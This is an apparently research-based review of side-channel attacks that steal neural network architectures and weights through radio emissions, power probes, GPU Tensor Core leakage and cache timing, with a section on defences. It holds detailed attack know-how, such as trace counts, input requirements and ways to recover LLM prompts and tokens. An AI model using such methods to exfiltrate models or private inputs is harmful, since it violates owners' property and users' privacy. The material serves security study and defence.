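The first figure is based on a count of moments, so a long convolution contributes far more to it than a short activation function. Edit distance is a stricter measure: the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the reconstructed list into the true one, divided by the length of the true list. ModelSpy's average was 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers. Variants of AlexNet averaged 0.046, and ResNet-101 was hardest at 0.20. Since ResNet-101 has at least 101 layers, its reconstruction needed at least twenty corrections. Maia and colleagues, with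 the sensor on the power cable, reconstructed the list of steps without error for 40 of 64 test networks and averaged 0.118, though on different cards and networks.

Xiao and colleagues also applied Maia and colleagues' method to their own radio recordings. It labelled 87.1 percent of moments correctly, but its edit distance was 0.49, meaning the list of layers it produced was about half wrong.

This matters for the tests at longer range, where the researchers report accuracy per moment but not edit distance. ModelSpy labelled 86.7 percent of moments correctly at five metres and 42.3 percent at seven. Its mistakes may damage the list less than the older method's, but its edit distance at five metres is probably well above 0.14. Accuracy on the settings fell less, from 88.4 percent close to the machine to 81.7 percent. Xiao and colleagues put the working range at six metres and mention a preliminary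 test in which a dish antenna worked from more than ten.

Walls made little difference. The plotted results show 97.1 percent of moments correct without a wall, 96.0 through wood, 96.1 through concrete and 96.3 through glass. The text gives only a looser bound, "above 90.1%". Concrete reduced accuracy on the settings most, from 88.4 to 85.7 percent. All the distance and wall tests used one model of card and 100 architectures.

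A mismatch between the attacker's equipment and the victim's reduced accuracy more than concrete did. When the attacker trained on one generation of graphics card and the victim used another, ModelSpy labelled 70.5 percent of moments correctly on average. For different cards of the same generation, the full grid of results gives averages of 91.6 percent within NVIDIA's 30 series and 85.5 percent within the 40 series, although the paper's text swaps these two figures. Software also matters. After training on PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, ModelSpy labelled only 66.9 percent of moments correctly when the victim used TensorFlow, a rival library. Training on both restored this to 95.0 percent. An attacker who doesn't know what the victim uses can therefore prepare for several possibilities, but the right one must be among them.

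### What the ModelSpy experiments leave open

The researchers ran all the networks themselves. Their attacker needs no contact with the victim, but nobody in the study recorded a stranger's service.

The reading network was not trained on the 260 test architectures, but its training data included the types of layers they use. ModelSpy can handle new arrangements of familiar layers, so it does much more than pick a design from a list. Xiao and colleagues say it has trouble with layers missing from the training data, such as convolutions with an even kernel size.

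The card also processed between 64 and 784 images at a time in these experiments. Larger batches keep more of the GPU busy, which strengthens the signal, and once the GPU is fully busy they make each layer run longer. Maia and colleagues recommend that the attacker pick a suitable batch size, about 64 to 96 images for networks that handle ordinary photographs, but a passive attacker can't choose it. If a hospital sends one X-ray at a time and the company processes each one immediately, the signal may be much weaker. Liang and colleagues found that a single image of 96×96 pixels produced enough signal on their card, while three images of 28×28 pixels did not. An X-ray is usually far larger, so one might well be enough, but the ModelSpy experiments don't cover this case.

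The evidence on language models is limited. ModelSpy reconstructed the architectures of BERT variants with an average edit distance of 0.093, but BERT is an older kind of language model that analyses text and doesn't hold conversations. For newer models, Xiao and colleagues show only plots of the radio signal, one labelled "Llama" and one labelled "ChatGPT", and no reconstruction. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the second label needs an explanation, which they don't give. They acknowledge that large language models often run on several GPUs, each of which emits its own signal, and suggest using a separate antenna for each GPU in future work.

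All five cards were consumer models with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. None of the experiments used data-centre processors or took place in a room full of similar machines, where the attacker would also have to get within range.

### Reconstructing layer by layer on a captured device

An attacker with physical access to the device can do better. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs neural networks in cameras and similar products. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip for the spot with the strongest emissions and left a probe there.

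Their method doesn't train a network in advance. They counted 5,528 plausible configurations for a single layer. To find the victim's first layer, the attacker loads each configuration onto the same device, records its trace, and keeps the configuration whose trace correlates best with the beginning of the victim's. The attacker then fixes that layer and tries all 5,528 configurations for the second, so two layers take about 11,000 recordings. Preparing for every pair of layers in advance would mean covering about 30 million combinations, because the first layer determines how much data the second receives and so changes its trace.

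Across 18 published models, the attack recovered an average of 99.91 percent of the settings. In one of the few errors, it identified a layer of 965 neurons as having 963. The search includes even kernel sizes, which ModelSpy has trouble with. The search takes about three hours per layer, or more than nine days for the 75 layers in the paper's version of ResNet-50.

The figure doesn't cover everything about a design. Many modern networks have shortcuts that carry data past several layers and add or join it to later results. Kurian and colleagues could detect the additions and joins, but often not where the second input came from. For additions, they found the source by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero and watching the signal weaken. Doing this on a stolen model would require carefully chosen inputs or deliberate faults, which they didn't attempt. In their accuracy tests, they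 assumed the attacker guesses these connections correctly.

TPUXtract is not passive by the definition used here, because the attacker feeds the device random inputs. The attack with the power-cable sensor is not passive either.

| Attack | Position of the sensor | Who starts the victim's runs | What the attacker knows about the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Millimetres from the GPU's power cable | The attacker, with a single batch | Their size, and the number in the batch if he wants the layer settings |
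| Liang and colleagues | Two metres away | Other people | Nothing for certain, but he can try a few common sizes |
| Kurian and colleagues | On the chip, without its heat sink | The attacker | Their size, and the random values he supplies |
| Xiao and colleagues | Up to about six metres away | Other people | Nothing |

None of the four attacks uses the input values to recover the architecture. Maia and colleagues needed a run to measure, and the content of the images made no difference. An attacker could presumably wait for someone else's batch if it were large enough and he could guess its size. An attacker who also wants the weights would need the input values. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from the same Google chip, and mentions medical images as an example of what such devices process.

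### What a stolen architecture is worth

Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image classifiers from their radio signals and trained each copy on the same data as the original. All four copies came within one percentage point of the originals on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs. This doesn't show that a thief without that data could do as well. The thief outside the X-ray company doesn't have the company's X-rays, so he would have to collect his own or get labels by querying the service, which would make the attack active.

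Accuracy after retraining is also a poor test of whether the copy has the right architecture. When Maia and colleagues did the same experiment, their original AlexNet scored 81.7 percent and its four reconstructions scored about 85 percent. A copy that beats the original by more than three points probably differs from it. Many similar architectures perform about equally well on CIFAR-10, so a copy can contain mistakes and still get a good score.

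The better-supported use is for adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes, which the attacker prepares on a surrogate. Xiao and colleagues used a simple method that changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the surrogate's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, L is the surrogate's error, and ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest. The size of the change, ε, is 0.03, which is barely visible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do.

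The average success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 32 percent with what the researchers call ensemble-based surrogates and about 54 percent with surrogates based on ModelSpy's reconstructions, a gain of 22.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, it rose from about 40 to 59 percent, a gain of 19.8 points.

The ensemble attack is probably a weaker baseline than its name suggests. An ensemble attack normally prepares each image to fool several surrogates at once. But in all ten cases, the published ensemble figure equals the average of the results for the five individual surrogates, rounded down. This looks like the success rate of an attacker who picks one of the five architectures at random. Images prepared to fool all five surrogates together might have done better.

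The individual results for CIFAR-10, in percent, also show how much of the architecture the attacker needed to know:

| Surrogate | AlexNet victim | VGG victim | ResNet-34 victim | ResNet-101 victim | Vision Transformer victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ensemble" | 17 | 31 | 42 | 41 | 24 |
| Best of the four wrong architectures | 17 | 40 | 60 | 56 | 20 |
| ModelSpy's reconstruction | 44 | 49 | 64 | 56 | 59 |
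| The exact architecture | 47 | 49 | 68 | 58 | 59 |

For each of the two ResNets, the best wrong architecture was the other ResNet, so an attacker who knew only that the victim was some kind of ResNet could have done about as well as one with ModelSpy's full list of layers. The reconstruction helped much more with AlexNet and the Vision Transformer, which had no similar architecture among the five. Even for those two, an attacker might have needed only to recognise the family, which is easier than reconstructing every layer.

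A surrogate with the same architecture as the victim isn't always the most effective, either. Maia and colleagues tested a stronger method of preparing the images, and images made with their reconstructions of ResNets fooled the originals in 84 to 99 percent of attempts. But against a VGG-16 victim, images made with the reconstructions succeeded in 55 to 77 percent of attempts. Images made with another VGG-16 succeeded in 74 percent, and those made with a ResNet-18 in 87 percent.

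Xiao and colleagues also expect a stolen architecture to help with query-based extraction and with finding out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, but their experiments cover only adversarial examples. All of these uses eventually require contact with the victim's model, even if the attacker only shows the prepared image to the face-recognition gate.

### Defences against emissions

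A defender can mask the signal with radio noise. Xiao and colleagues placed a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the victim's computer, which reduced ModelSpy's accuracy per moment from 97.1 to 88.4 percent. At two metres the effect almost disappeared. The access point transmitted near the attacker's listening frequency but not on it, so a purpose-built jammer should do better. But the leak extends from 5 to 6 GHz, and a jammer covering that whole range would also disrupt the Wi-Fi networks that use it.

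Another option is to give the GPU additional work, which changes the signal at its source. Maia and colleagues increased this background load in steps, and when it took up 45 to 50 percent of the GPU, fewer than half of the attacker's labels were correct. The networks they wanted to protect used between 10 and 45 percent, so the dummy work needed at least as much of the processor as the real work. This uses more electricity and slows the service down, and the researchers note that it could affect the GPU's lifespan. Their attacker had trained only on clean signals, so one that also trained on signals with background loads might label more accurately.

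The defender can instead add false steps to the network. Maia and colleagues inserted convolutions and other operations whose results the network never used. Their attack identified each operation correctly but couldn't tell that its result was unused, so the reconstructed architecture was wrong. The extra steps slow the network in proportion to their number and size. Liang and colleagues propose steps that need less computation, such as ten ReLU functions in a row, which give the same result as one. Kurian and colleagues propose putting dummy operations in different places on each run, which should disrupt their own method because it depends on aligning traces. However, an attacker with many recordings might be able to filter out steps that move, whereas a false step that stays in the same place looks like part of the architecture.

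Small batches weaken the signal, and Maia and colleagues suggest processing a single image at a time where that is practical. This wastes much of a GPU's capacity on a busy service, and the result for a single 96×96 image suggests it may not be enough. Liang and colleagues consider shrinking the images too, but the network may then make more mistakes. The defender could also run the network on unusual software, because the attacker can't easily train on software he doesn't have. The drop to 66.9 percent between PyTorch and TensorFlow supports this, though the protection lasts only until the attacker gets a copy of the software.

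None of the four studies tests shielding. In principle, a closed metal enclosure blocks radio waves well, but a computer needs openings for air and cables that let some of the signal out. Xiao and colleagues measured their distances from the outside of the victim's computer, so its ordinary case didn't block enough of the signal. A shielded room would block more but be more expensive. Neither would help against a sensor already placed beside the power cable, inside the shield.

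## Measurements that recover weights, and the inputs they need

Unlike ModelSpy, attacks that recover weights from physical leakage have so far needed the exact input that produced each trace. Researchers first demonstrated them on microcontrollers, then on the general-purpose cores of small GPUs, and in 2026 on Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in large models.

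### From microcontrollers to small GPUs

Batina and colleagues attacked two microcontrollers, an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, with a probe over the chip. They used correlation power analysis with known inputs to estimate weights one at a time to within 0.01. They also point out that an attack that misses a weight's exact value can still reveal its approximate value.

A GPU is a harder target because it runs many threads at once, and their timing varies from run to run. In *BarraCUDA* (2023, published at USENIX Security in 2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, two NVIDIA boards for devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heat sinks and placed a small probe between capacitors next to the chip. The attacker already knew the architecture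 and had an identical board for profiling.

Whether the attacker had to choose the inputs depended on how the chip stored its numbers. The Jetson Nano used 16-bit fractions and added one product at a time to each running sum. Each new sum therefore contained only one unknown weight, and random known inputs were enough. The Orin Nano used 8-bit integers, and one instruction added four products at once:

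z′ = z + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Each weight has 256 possible values, so the four together have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. An attacker who can choose the inputs can set x₂, x₃ and x₄ to zero, which leaves only 256 values to test. The first layer in the experiment was an exception, because its images had a single channel and each sum depended on only one weight.

The summary of results lists 9,564 weights and biases from two layers on the Jetson Nano, using up to 20 million traces. For the Orin Nano, it lists 316 from one layer, using 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million. Another passage describes extracting "a kernel from its first two convolutional layers", so the researchers may not have run the full analysis on all 9,564. Recording took ten days for the 16-bit numbers and one day for the 8-bit ones. The analysis took about six minutes for each 16-bit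 weight, or about 40 days for 9,564 of them if done one after another.

The complete model, a version of the image classifier EfficientNet, has millions of weights, and extracting each million would take about eleven years at that rate. The work is easy to divide among many processors. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to extract the whole model, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

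In the deeper 8-bit layers, a passive attacker might not have to choose inputs. ReLU produces many zeros, so some runs will have zeros in the right three places by chance, and Horvath and colleagues suggest keeping only those traces. If half the values were zero, independently of one another, one run in eight would qualify, and the average would rise from 300,000 traces to 2.4 million. The attacker would still need the original inputs and the earlier weights to know which runs to keep.

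### Tensor Cores

For *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues returned to the Orin Nano, raised its clock from 625 to 920 MHz, and ran a two-layer network that used the Tensor Cores. Each layer had 32 kernels of 3×3 weights, and they recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. To decide where to put the probe, they photographed the bare chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, and looked for the repeated blocks of the GPU.

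A Tensor Core instruction can combine up to sixteen weights in one result. In this layer it combined four, so the researchers again set three inputs to zero and gave the remaining one a random value. They expect that an attacker who couldn't do this would need more traces and would have to search for all four weights at once, a 32-bit search. As a compromise, an attacker could set two inputs to zero and search for two weights at a time, which means 65,536 combinations, but this also requires choosing the inputs.

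Parallel computation usually adds noise, but here it helped. The instruction multiplies the same weight by sixteen different inputs at the same time. Earlier attacks predicted the leakage of one running sum and treated the other fifteen as noise. Horvath and colleagues predicted the total:

P = HD(z₁, z₁′) + HD(z₂, z₂′) + … + HD(z₁₆, z₁₆′)

where HD counts the bits that flip when a new sum replaces an old one. If all sixteen leak equally and independently, the correlation with the measurements is four times as high as for a single sum. The number of traces needed falls roughly with the square of the correlation, so the ideal saving is sixteenfold.

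The chip also uses the same weight at other moments, as the kernel slides across the image. The researchers combined the measurements t₁ and t₂ from two such moments as (t₁ + t₂)² and correlated the result with the sum of the two predictions. In a single example, the eighth weight of the first kernel, the correct value ranked first after about 10,000 traces when they combined three moments.

The Kraken paper gives two averages for the method without combined moments. One sentence says 300,000 traces, and the next says 100,000, "in contrast to millions" for BarraCUDA. The intended figure is probably 100,000, because BarraCUDA already averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board, so the higher figure would be no improvement. The comparison with millions is also misleading, because it sets Kraken's average against BarraCUDA's 16-bit results or its worst case. If 100,000 is right, Kraken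 needs about a third as many traces as BarraCUDA for 8-bit weights, though on a faster clock and a more parallel unit.

### A language model from one metre away

Horvath and colleagues also pointed an antenna at a desktop graphics card, an RTX 4090, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with public weights. They tuned the receiver to the processor's clock at 2,565 MHz because they expected it to carry more information about individual numbers than the memory's signal, which was much stronger.

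Most of this work consisted of leakage tests. The researchers recorded one group of traces with a particular weight fixed and another with it varying at random, then tested whether the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. With 300,000 traces, they found differences for weights in the model's first layer. The signal therefore depends on the weight, but working out the weight's value from it is much harder. They could also count the tokens (words or word fragments) that the model generated, because the signal showed a separate pass through the model for each one.

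They then tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices in the first layer, with the antenna one metre from the chip and a pane of glass in between. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights that the chip combined with the target, which left 5,106 candidates. They recorded two million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the repeats. The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third, so they recovered one weight exactly and narrowed down the other two. They say that the attack is not yet practical.

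| Attack | Weights | Traces | Position of the probe | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | 9,564, including biases | Up to 20 million | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | Known |
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Orin Nano | 316 | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | Known for this layer, generally chosen for others |
| Kraken, Jetson Orin Nano | 288 | Probably 100,000 on average | On or just beside the bare chip | Chosen |
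| Kraken, RTX 4090 | One exactly and two approximately, with seven neighbours given for each | 2 million | One metre away, behind glass | Known, each repeated 500 times |

### The cost of a small fine-tuning update

A thief may not need all the weights of a language model. Many companies start from a public model and train only a small correction to it, for instance with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Horvath and colleagues consider the most promising target. For a matrix W of 2048×2048 weights, a LoRA update of rank 8 has the form

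W′ = W + B · A

where B has 2048 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 2048 columns. The company trains 2 · 8 · 2048 = 32,768 new weights, compared with about 4.2 million in the full matrix.

On the RTX 4090, each result the attacker can observe combines eight products, one of which involves the target weight. If the inputs to the other seven products stay fixed, those products add up to an unknown constant with at most 2³² possible values. The attacker has to guess this constant together with the target weight, which has about 2¹² possible values, so Horvath and colleagues put the upper bound at 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight. For 32,768 (2¹⁵) weights, the upper bound is 2⁵⁹ guesses, or about 6 × 10¹⁷.

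BarraCUDA's analysis tested about 35,000 candidates in six minutes. At that speed, 2⁵⁹ guesses would take nearly 190 million years. The far-field experiment had far fewer traces to compare after averaging, so each guess might take a thousandth of the time, but the search would still need about 190,000 years of computing, split across the attacker's machines. If the attacker somehow knew the seven neighbours every time, as in the proof of concept, the whole update would take about 170 million guesses, or less than three weeks at BarraCUDA's speed.

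The bound also depends on holding seven inputs fixed while the eighth varies. An attacker can't do this by choosing words, because each token enters the first layer as an embedding, a fixed list of 2,048 numbers. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker on a language model would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, but they haven't demonstrated this. Their experiment targeted weights of the public model, not of an update.

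### How early errors spoil later layers

The attacker has to recover the layers in order, so a mistake in one makes the next harder to attack. Suppose a weight in the second layer is 3 and its true input is 5. The product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four 1 bits. If errors in the first layer lead the attacker to compute an input of 6, the attacker predicts a product of 18, or 10010, which has only two 1 bits, so the prediction is wrong even for the correct weight.

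In their survey, Horváth and colleagues roughly estimate how such errors grow. They assume that each value coming out of the first layer has a random error with variance σ², and that each value in the second layer depends on 27 of those first-layer values. The errors then add up to a variance of 27σ², so a typical error becomes about five times as large. This calculation implicitly assumes that the second layer's weights have a size of about 1. Smaller weights would reduce the growth, and with weights of about 0.2 the errors would hardly grow.

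The researchers also simulated what an imperfect copy is worth. They took trained image classifiers, added random noise to the weights, and compared the copy's accuracy with the correlation r between the original and noisy weights. MobileNet, a compact network for phones, needed a correlation above 0.9994 to stay above 77.8 percent accuracy. If s is the spread of the original weights and σ the spread of the noise, then

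r = 1 / √(1 + (σ/s)²)

so a correlation of 0.9994 corresponds to noise of only about 3.5 percent of the weights' spread. DenseNet-121 tolerated about 8 percent before falling below 80 percent accuracy, although it has more than four times as many layers as MobileNet. Within one family the deeper networks did worse: ResNet-152 was more sensitive than ResNet-18.

Horváth and colleagues put the best accuracy of current extraction methods at 99.75 percent and conclude that these methods can't extract MobileNet. They don't explain whether this percentage measures the same thing as their correlation. By their figures, a copy of DenseNet-121 would still work at that level. A small error in one weight may do little harm, as Batina and colleagues argued, but small errors in every weight can ruin the copy.

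The simulations add noise to all the weights at once instead of carrying out the attack layer by layer, so they show how much error a finished copy can tolerate but not how much would accumulate during an attack. Modern number formats may help the attacker, because an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so a successful attack recovers it exactly and passes no error on to the next layer. For networks whose weights are single bits, the survey reports that the best method recovered all of them correctly. An attacker with some data of their own could also repair a damaged copy by training it further.

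### Where a passive observer could get inputs

The traces may be easy to collect. A traffic camera that analyses 30 images a second produces 300,000 traces in under three hours and 20 million in about eight days. Hospitals that send a thousand X-rays a day would need 300 days to produce 300,000 traces and 55 years to produce 20 million. A passive attacker would therefore do better with the camera than with the X-ray company, if he could find out exactly which images the camera analysed.

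He could mount his own camera beside it and film the same road, but the pixel values would differ because the two cameras would have slightly different positions, lenses and sensor noise. An error of one unit is enough to turn four predicted 1 bits into two, as in the example above. He would also have to reproduce how the victim's software crops and resizes each image. Deep shadow and overexposed sky might give both cameras the same values, 0 or the maximum, but those values hardly vary, and correlation power analysis needs variation. Holding a printed pattern in front of the victim's camera would give him more control, but he would then be supplying inputs and would no longer be passive.

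Text is easier to copy exactly. Many language-model services put a fixed set of instructions, the system prompt, in front of every conversation. If the attacker knows this prompt and the model is based on a public one, he can look up each token's embedding to get the exact inputs to the first layer. He can also average the prompt's traces across conversations, as Horvath and colleagues did with their repeated inputs. However, a prompt of a few hundred tokens offers much less variety than their 4,000 different inputs. The service may also process the prompt once and reuse the result, which would leave few traces of it. If the model is wholly secret, the attacker would not know the embeddings, because they are among the weights he is trying to steal.

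An attacker could also intercept the inputs on their way to the model. Horváth and colleagues caution that the inputs may be encrypted in transit and decrypted only for the computation, so even someone with physical access to the device couldn't read them from its connections. Inputs are therefore easiest to get at either end of this path. The survey describes a hypothetical hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine. The employee might also be able to save the images, but would need them exactly as the model received them and would have to match each one to its trace. If the employee can tap an unencrypted link that carries the weights, he can copy them directly, without inputs or traces.

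### Recovering inputs from the same traces

The attacker's remaining option is to read the inputs from the traces and then use them to find the weights. This is often circular, because methods that recover exact inputs generally need the weights first. Language models are the most interesting test, because an attacker who recovers one token from a model with public embeddings learns all 2,048 exact values of that token's embedding at once.

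Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recovered text from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer. They held a probe under the circuit board, below the processor, and recorded a trace of the last step of each pass, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. They trained a neural network on about 1,700 labelled traces for each of 50 words, mostly medical. On new traces, the network identified which of the 50 words the model had generated with 97.2 percent accuracy.

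They also trained a network to reconstruct the model's hidden state, the list of 2,048 numbers from which it computes those scores. They multiplied the reconstruction by the model's public vocabulary matrix to rank all 128,256 tokens. The correct token came first in 94.3 percent of traces for the 50 trained words. For words outside the training set, a version adapted to them put the correct token among the top 100 in 67 percent of traces, but almost never in the top five.

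The attack also reconstructed the user's prompt from the same hidden state. The reconstruction contained the right keyword in 88.7 percent of cases, but the wording differed from the original. For example, when the user had asked the model to say "hello coping" with nothing else, the attack produced an instruction to write it once with no extra words. A paraphrase like this is enough to invade someone's privacy, but not for correlation power analysis, which needs the exact tokens.

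The attack requires the victim's weights to be public. Alhalawani and colleagues used them to record the correct hidden states during profiling, to turn reconstructed states into tokens, and to generate about 2.7 million examples for training the prompt reconstruction. So this work doesn't provide the inputs needed to recover a secret model's weights. The attack on 50 words comes closest, because it needs only a working copy of the model to profile, not the weights. Someone could buy a product with a sealed model, note the words it displays and label the traces with them, but would still lack the embeddings that turn words into inputs.

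An attacker may be able to obtain the known inputs if the victim's model is a secret update to a public one. A language model uses each token it generates as its next input, so the attacker could profile the public version, recover the victim's output tokens, and use their public embeddings as known inputs. If 2.8 percent of the tokens were wrong, the correlation would fall by about the same percentage, and the attacker would need roughly 6 percent more traces to compensate. Deeper layers are harder to attack this way because their inputs depend on every earlier token in the conversation.

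Nobody appears to have tried this. The 97.2 percent figure also comes from favourable conditions, with 50 words in a fixed position, a fixed processor speed, and an electrical signal marking the start of the relevant computation. An unconstrained conversation would contain many words outside the list, and the update would change the hidden states the attacker had profiled.

### Attacks that use a side channel to save queries

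Attackers can also combine traces with queries. They are then no longer passive, but the traces reduce the number of queries they need.

Zhang, Ding and Fei, in *Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel*, used the energy meter built into Intel processors, which software can read without extra equipment. The victim model ran inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the computer's operating system can't read. The attacker knew the architecture, sent queries, saw the outputs and used the energy readings to tell whether each ReLU was on or off.

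The benefit is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = a₁ · ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ · ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Each wⱼ is a neuron's list of weights. As long as no ReLU switches, the output changes linearly with the input, and its slope is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the neurons that are on. If the attacker finds two inputs between which only neuron 3 switches, the slopes differ by a₃w₃, which gives that neuron's weights up to a common factor. Without the side channel, the attacker would have to work out from the outputs alone which neuron had switched. Zhang and colleagues needed only 0.8 percent as many queries as earlier work for a five-layer network, and also recovered a small convolutional network, LeNet-5.

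The attack uses fewer queries but takes more time. The meter updates only about every 50 microseconds, too slowly to measure a single ReLU, so the attacker made the enclave repeat the operation ten million times. Each reading then came to about 1,350 joules, which takes about 20 seconds on a processor drawing 65 watts. The researchers took three readings of each neuron to cut the error rate from around 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

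Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, also attacked a model in an SGX enclave, but watched which pages of memory it used. Functions such as sigmoid and tanh rely on an exponential function, and common software computes this in different ways for different ranges of input. An attacker with full control of the operating system can advance the enclave one instruction at a time and see which way it takes. By changing an input until the program switches from one to the other, the attacker learns when a neuron's sum crosses a known boundary T. If all other inputs are zero, the crossing at x gives

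w · x + b = T

and a second crossing at another known boundary provides enough information to solve for both w and b.

For a network with eleven inputs, Spielman and colleagues recovered all first-layer weights and biases with an average error below 1 percent. After an initial calibration, their attack used about 20 queries per input per weight, and it didn't need the model's answers. They compare this with an earlier attack that used only the answers and needed around 100 queries per parameter. They recovered weights in deeper layers only partially and under specific conditions. The hard-label attack on neural networks also combines a side channel with a search of this kind.

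### Masking and shuffling

Both defences come from cryptography and make it harder to predict the leakage of a weight even for an attacker who knows every input.

Masking splits a secret number into random parts. Suppose the weight is 3 and the input is 5. In one run the chip draws the random number 7 and computes (3 − 7) · 5 = −20 and 7 · 5 = 35, which add up to 15. In the next run it draws −2 and computes 25 and −10. The attacker knows the input but not the random number, and so can't predict either product. Real designs use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each part on its own is equally likely to take any value.

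The chip now has to do at least twice as many multiplications, and it can't apply ReLU to each part separately. ReLU would turn −20 into 0 and leave 35 unchanged, giving 35 instead of 15. Horváth and colleagues describe masked designs for networks with one-bit weights and note that masking makes the chip slower and takes up more of its area. Attackers can also combine measurements from the moments when the chip handles the two parts. Cryptographers developed this technique to defeat masking, and Horváth and colleagues used it in Kraken to reduce the number of traces. Against a masked network, it would need more traces than an ordinary attack because it has to cope with the noise at both moments.

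Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications on every run. With nine weights in a kernel, the multiplication the attacker is targeting happens at any given moment in only one run out of nine. The correlation falls to a ninth, so the attack needs about 81 times as many traces, or 24 million instead of 300,000. By adding up the measurements from all nine moments, an attacker can reduce this to about nine times as many, or 2.7 million. These estimates apply only to attacks on the products. Shuffling hinders attacks on running sums more, because the attacker no longer knows which products are already in the sum.

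Horvath and colleagues propose a lower-overhead defense for 16-bit weights. The chip normally starts each running sum at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it starts with the bias instead, it does no extra arithmetic, but the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the search from 2¹⁶ to 2³² combinations. This doesn't work for the 8-bit networks they studied, because those store the bias in a different format.

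BarraCUDA and Kraken discuss masking and shuffling as defences but don't test either against their attacks. Neither is meant to hide the architecture. A masked layer takes longer to run, but the time still depends on its size, and shuffling changes the order of the multiplications without changing their number.

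## Spy programs on shared processors

If the X-ray company rents part of a cloud server, a thief may be able to spy on its model without an antenna by renting another part of the same server and running his own program there. The operating system prevents that program from reading the company's memory, so he can't copy the model directly. But the two programs share hardware, and the speed of each depends a little on what the other is doing. Researchers have used these differences in speed mainly to recover architectures. Attacks on Intel enclaves have recovered weights from a similar position, but they also had to send queries.

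### Counting loops in a matrix multiplication

A processor keeps recently used data and instructions in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than main memory. The largest cache usually serves all the processor's cores, so one program can push another's data out of it. A program can also tell whether data was still in the cache by timing how long it takes to read.

Attackers use this in two ways. In Flush+Reload, the spy and the victim share some memory, such as a single copy of a software library. The spy removes a piece of that memory from the cache, waits, and times how long the piece takes to read again. A fast read means the victim has used that piece since the spy removed it. Prime+Probe doesn't require shared memory. The spy fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and times how long the data takes to read again. A slow read means the victim has pushed some of the data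 out of the cache.

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, used both methods to read the sizes of a network's layers. Common software for neural networks turns each convolutional layer into a multiplication of two matrices, one with m rows and k columns and the other with k rows and n columns, where

m = the number of positions the kernel takes on the image

k = D · R²

n = the number of kernels in the layer

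Here R is the width of a kernel and D is the number of kernels in the previous layer. An attacker who learns m, k and n can work out the layer's settings. For example, if k is 576 and the previous layer has 64 kernels, then R² is 576/64 = 9, so the kernels are 3×3.

The spy learns these sizes because the matrices are too big for the cache. OpenBLAS, the library used in the main experiments, cuts them into blocks and processes the blocks in three nested loops. If the blocks measure P, Q and S along the three dimensions, the loops run ⌈m/P⌉, ⌈k/Q⌉ and ⌈n/S⌉ times, with ⌈ ⌉ meaning rounding up. The block sizes are constants in the library's public code, so the attacker only has to count how many times each loop runs.

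The attacker can't watch the loops directly because their instructions are too close together in memory to tell apart, so he watches the functions they call. One function copies a block of the first matrix into a buffer, another copies part of the second, and a third multiplies them. In one recording, the first function ran once, the second ran eleven times, and the first then ran twice more. The researchers could tell from this that the innermost loop had three rounds.

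The count alone gives the size only to the nearest block. For a more exact figure, the attacker uses the fact that OpenBLAS splits the remainder evenly between the last two rounds, which therefore take less time. If the innermost loop runs i times, then

m = (i − 2) · P + 2 · (t_last / t_normal) · P

Suppose P is 100, the loop runs five times, and each of the last two rounds takes 0.8 times as long as a normal one. Then m is 3 × 100 + 2 × 80 = 460. The attacker finds k in the same way and gets n from a finer count of the copying steps.

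If a dimension is smaller than two blocks, there is no normal round to compare with, so the attacker gets only a range. The attacker can often narrow that range because neighbouring layers have to fit together. In ResNet-50, the spy program measured m as 3,072 for one layer and between 524 and 1,536 for the next. Between layers, m can only shrink by a factor that is a square number. Dividing by 4 gives 768, which is in the range, and dividing by 9 gives 341, which is too small. The estimate was therefore 768, and the true value was 784.

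An attacker can also detect shortcuts between layers. When the network adds two layers' results together, the pause before the next multiplication is longer than the matrix sizes would explain. The two results must have the same dimensions, so the attacker can narrow down where the shortcut started.

### How much the search shrinks

Yan and colleagues report in the version published at USENIX Security in 2020 that the attack reduced the number of possible architectures from more than 5.4 × 10¹² to 16 for VGG-16, and from more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for ResNet-50.

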